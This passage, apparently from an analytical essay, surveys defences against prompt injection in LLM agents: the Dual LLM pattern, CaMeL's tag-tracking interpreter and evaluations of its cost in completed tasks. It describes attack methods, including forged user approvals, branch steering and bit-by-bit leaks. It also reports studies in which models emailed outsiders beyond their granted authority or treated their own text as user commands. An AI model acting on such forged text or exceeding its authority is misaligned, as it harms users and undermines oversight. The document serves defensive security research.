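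Attackers also have fewer chances to practise on an employee, who would probably become suspicious after a dozen strange requests. A model may have no memory of failed attempts in other conversations, and millions of people may use copies of it that respond in much the same way. An attack can also transfer between companies' models. The emails that worked best against Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro, without further revision.

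### Low stakes

Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because attackers look for the 1% that gets through. This is right when one successful attack does serious damage, but in many uses of language models it doesn't.

Relying on a label might be acceptable for an assistant that only summarises public web pages but reckless for one that can pay invoices of up to $50,000 without approval. If the label fails to stop 0.1% of attacks, 1,000 attacks produce one success on average. That may mean one bad summary from the first assistant, but the expected loss from the second could be as high as $50,000.

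A label can be a useful safeguard without being a security boundary, provided that something else limits the damage. Impossibility proofs don't conflict with this. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) has an "infinite-error" result about rules for model output, but notes that the result sets no minimum for the average error and does not determine how likely or costly an attack is. Infinitely many errors can still be a tiny fraction of all possible texts.

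### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a way to limit the damage by dividing the assistant into three parts:

- A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text.
- A quarantined model reads untrusted text, but has no tools.
- A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and passes information between the models.

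If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works as follows:

1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the text of the email to the quarantined model.
3. The controller stores the summary as `$VAR2` and tells the privileged model only that it is ready.
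4. The privileged model asks the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

The email can make the quarantined model write a false summary, but the privileged model receives only variable names, so the email cannot make it delete the user's files. The controller may pass the quarantined model's answer to the privileged model if it can check that the answer is on a fixed list, such as "urgent" or "not urgent".

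Willison called the solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants more complicated and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model would defeat it. It also assumes that users never paste in an attacker's text themselves.

### CaMeL

The dual-model pattern has another weakness, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind identified in 2025. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model has to extract Bob's address from some meeting notes. An attacker who can write in the notes could get that model to return a different address, and the privileged model would then send the document to the wrong person.

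Debenedetti and colleagues designed a system called CaMeL to prevent this. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before any part of the system reads untrusted text, and a special interpreter runs the program. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026) that the interpreter tags each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the call, its arguments and their tags, and then allows or denies the call.

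Here is how this works when a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send Bob a reminder:

| Step in the program | What carries it out | Effect of the tags |
|---|---|---|
| Get the last email | A tool | The email counts as untrusted |
| Find Bob's address in it | The quarantined model | The address counts as untrusted too, because it came from the email |
| Send the reminder | A tool, after the policy check | The policy allows it if the address is already a trusted one, and otherwise the system can ask the user |

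CaMeL's tags are also labels, but CaMeL keeps them outside the text and conventional code acts on them, so nothing written in an email can make that code ignore a tag.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, distinguish protecting control flow from protecting data flow. Separating the models protects control flow, so untrusted text cannot add steps to the program or change their order. It does not protect data flow, meaning the values the steps use. CaMeL's policies protect data flow only where someone has written suitable rules.

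An attacker can also influence which of the planned branches the program takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. For example, a web-browsing program might include a step that closes a cookie notice if one appears. An advertisement that looks like a cookie notice could then get the agent to click on it without adding any step to the program.

### The cost in completed tasks

Published accounts differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it as stopping nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo's office tasks with "comparable task performance". Two later tests on AgentDojo found a much larger reduction. *SecureClaw* (2026) used an adapted version of the released code, and *Kairos* (2026) ran CaMeL with GPT-4.1 and its security policies switched on.

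| Test | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) |
| *Kairos* | 0.4% | About 40% |

The policies probably explain much of the disagreement. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report that switching them on halved the share of banking tasks CaMeL completed. Both later papers also present rival defences, so CaMeL may have been tuned less carefully for their tests than its designers would have tuned it. In the Kairos test, a less restrictive system called Progent completed about 80% of ordinary tasks but let 5.4% of attacks succeed.

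Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect this way, because the privileged model has to plan every click without seeing the screen. Foerster and colleagues had that model write branches in advance for many situations. Its programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 for AgentDojo tasks, and the system retained at most 57% of the performance of leading models. That version also had no policies on data flow. A policy can restrict who receives an email, but the effect of a click at given coordinates depends on what is on the screen.

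### What remains open

Tag tracking can also have gaps. Garby and colleagues found one in how CaMeL handles conditions. Suppose a program sets a public variable to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a secret bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the change never happens, so CaMeL never tags the variable as secret, even though the "yes" reveals that the balance is high. They also found that CaMeL's retries after a blocked attempt can leak a secret one bit at a time. An attacker normally has no control over the program, so exploiting these gaps may be difficult in practice.

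Garby and colleagues built an alternative with a computer-checked proof that every program in their language respects the tags, apart from exceptions the programmer states explicitly. The proof also doesn't cover what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. Their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on banking tasks, and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL does when run without policies. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a program's running time can also leak information, even when the controls on data work. When several agents work together, there are more routes that need to be controlled. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to such systems, but inherits the gap with conditions and still permits branch steering.

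A correct mechanism can also enforce a bad policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which required human approval for many network commands but exempted one that could send data out. Some requirements, such as a rule that every security ticket must eventually be closed, can't be enforced by checking a single tool call. Nikolaou and colleagues add a step that checks the whole program against such rules before it runs.

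The hardest limitation is that the privileged model cannot plan a task whose steps are in the untrusted text, such as installing software by following its README. Letting the model read that text would remove the protection. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who accept this trade-off and constrain agents "to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks".

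### User approval recorded as text

Many agents ask for permission before a risky action, and the user's answer becomes part of the conversation. If the model recognises approval by how it sounds, an outsider can fake it. The most common successful strategy in the email experiments was to forge an earlier message from the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had identified a plainer version of the claim as a prompt injection, but described the forged message as something the user had "explicitly stated".

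This can happen without an attacker. Ye and colleagues report that Claude sometimes writes text that sounds like a user's command and later treats it as one, so a model could in effect approve its own actions.

Models can also treat a genuine approval as covering more than it does. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents emails from a colleague that contained two requests, one within the authority the user had granted and one that required writing to an outsider without permission. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. An explicit rule against doing so reduced these figures to 12%, 0% and 0%.

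Software can solve much of this problem by recording an approval when the user presses a button, tying it to one action with its exact details, and checking it before the action runs. This check does not rely on the model to determine whether the user agreed. But people who receive too many approval requests may start approving them without reading, so the software should ask only when an action is risky.

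### Reasoning marked as the model's own

A model that recognises its own reasoning by style may treat an outsider's imitation as a conclusion it has already reached. A model that has learned to reject imitations could also reject its own reasoning when the style is unusual, for instance after a program has shortened its earlier notes.

Software can record which tokens the model generated and keep that record where outsiders cannot edit it. People who monitor the reasoning can then be sure where it came from. The record does not help the model in the same way, because the reasoning still has to go back into the input with all the other text. A policy check on tool calls can block a harmful call that results from forged reasoning, but it does not cover a harmful answer in plain text.

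### Instructions that developers endorse

Developers might also reserve a tag for instructions they endorse, so that a model can distinguish these from other people's claims about what the developers want. If the model infers endorsement from style instead, it could treat any text that sounds like official policy as endorsed and fail to recognize a genuine instruction in unusual wording. Training makes this mistake likely because the developers write all the endorsed text, so its style and its tag would nearly always agree, as in the two-cue example.

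The consequences could be worse than with an ordinary user tag, because endorsed instructions may tell the model how to treat every other source, including what counts as approval. A digital signature would not solve the problem. Software could verify the signature and remove the tag from unsigned text, but this only prevents forgery, which properly sanitised special tokens already prevent. The model would still have to rely on the tag, and developers could test whether it does by putting casually worded instructions inside the tag and official-sounding ones outside it.

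Checks outside the model are less useful here than for approvals. They can stop a misled model from sending a file, but they would not normally detect that it gave a user advice based on a policy the model's developers never wrote.
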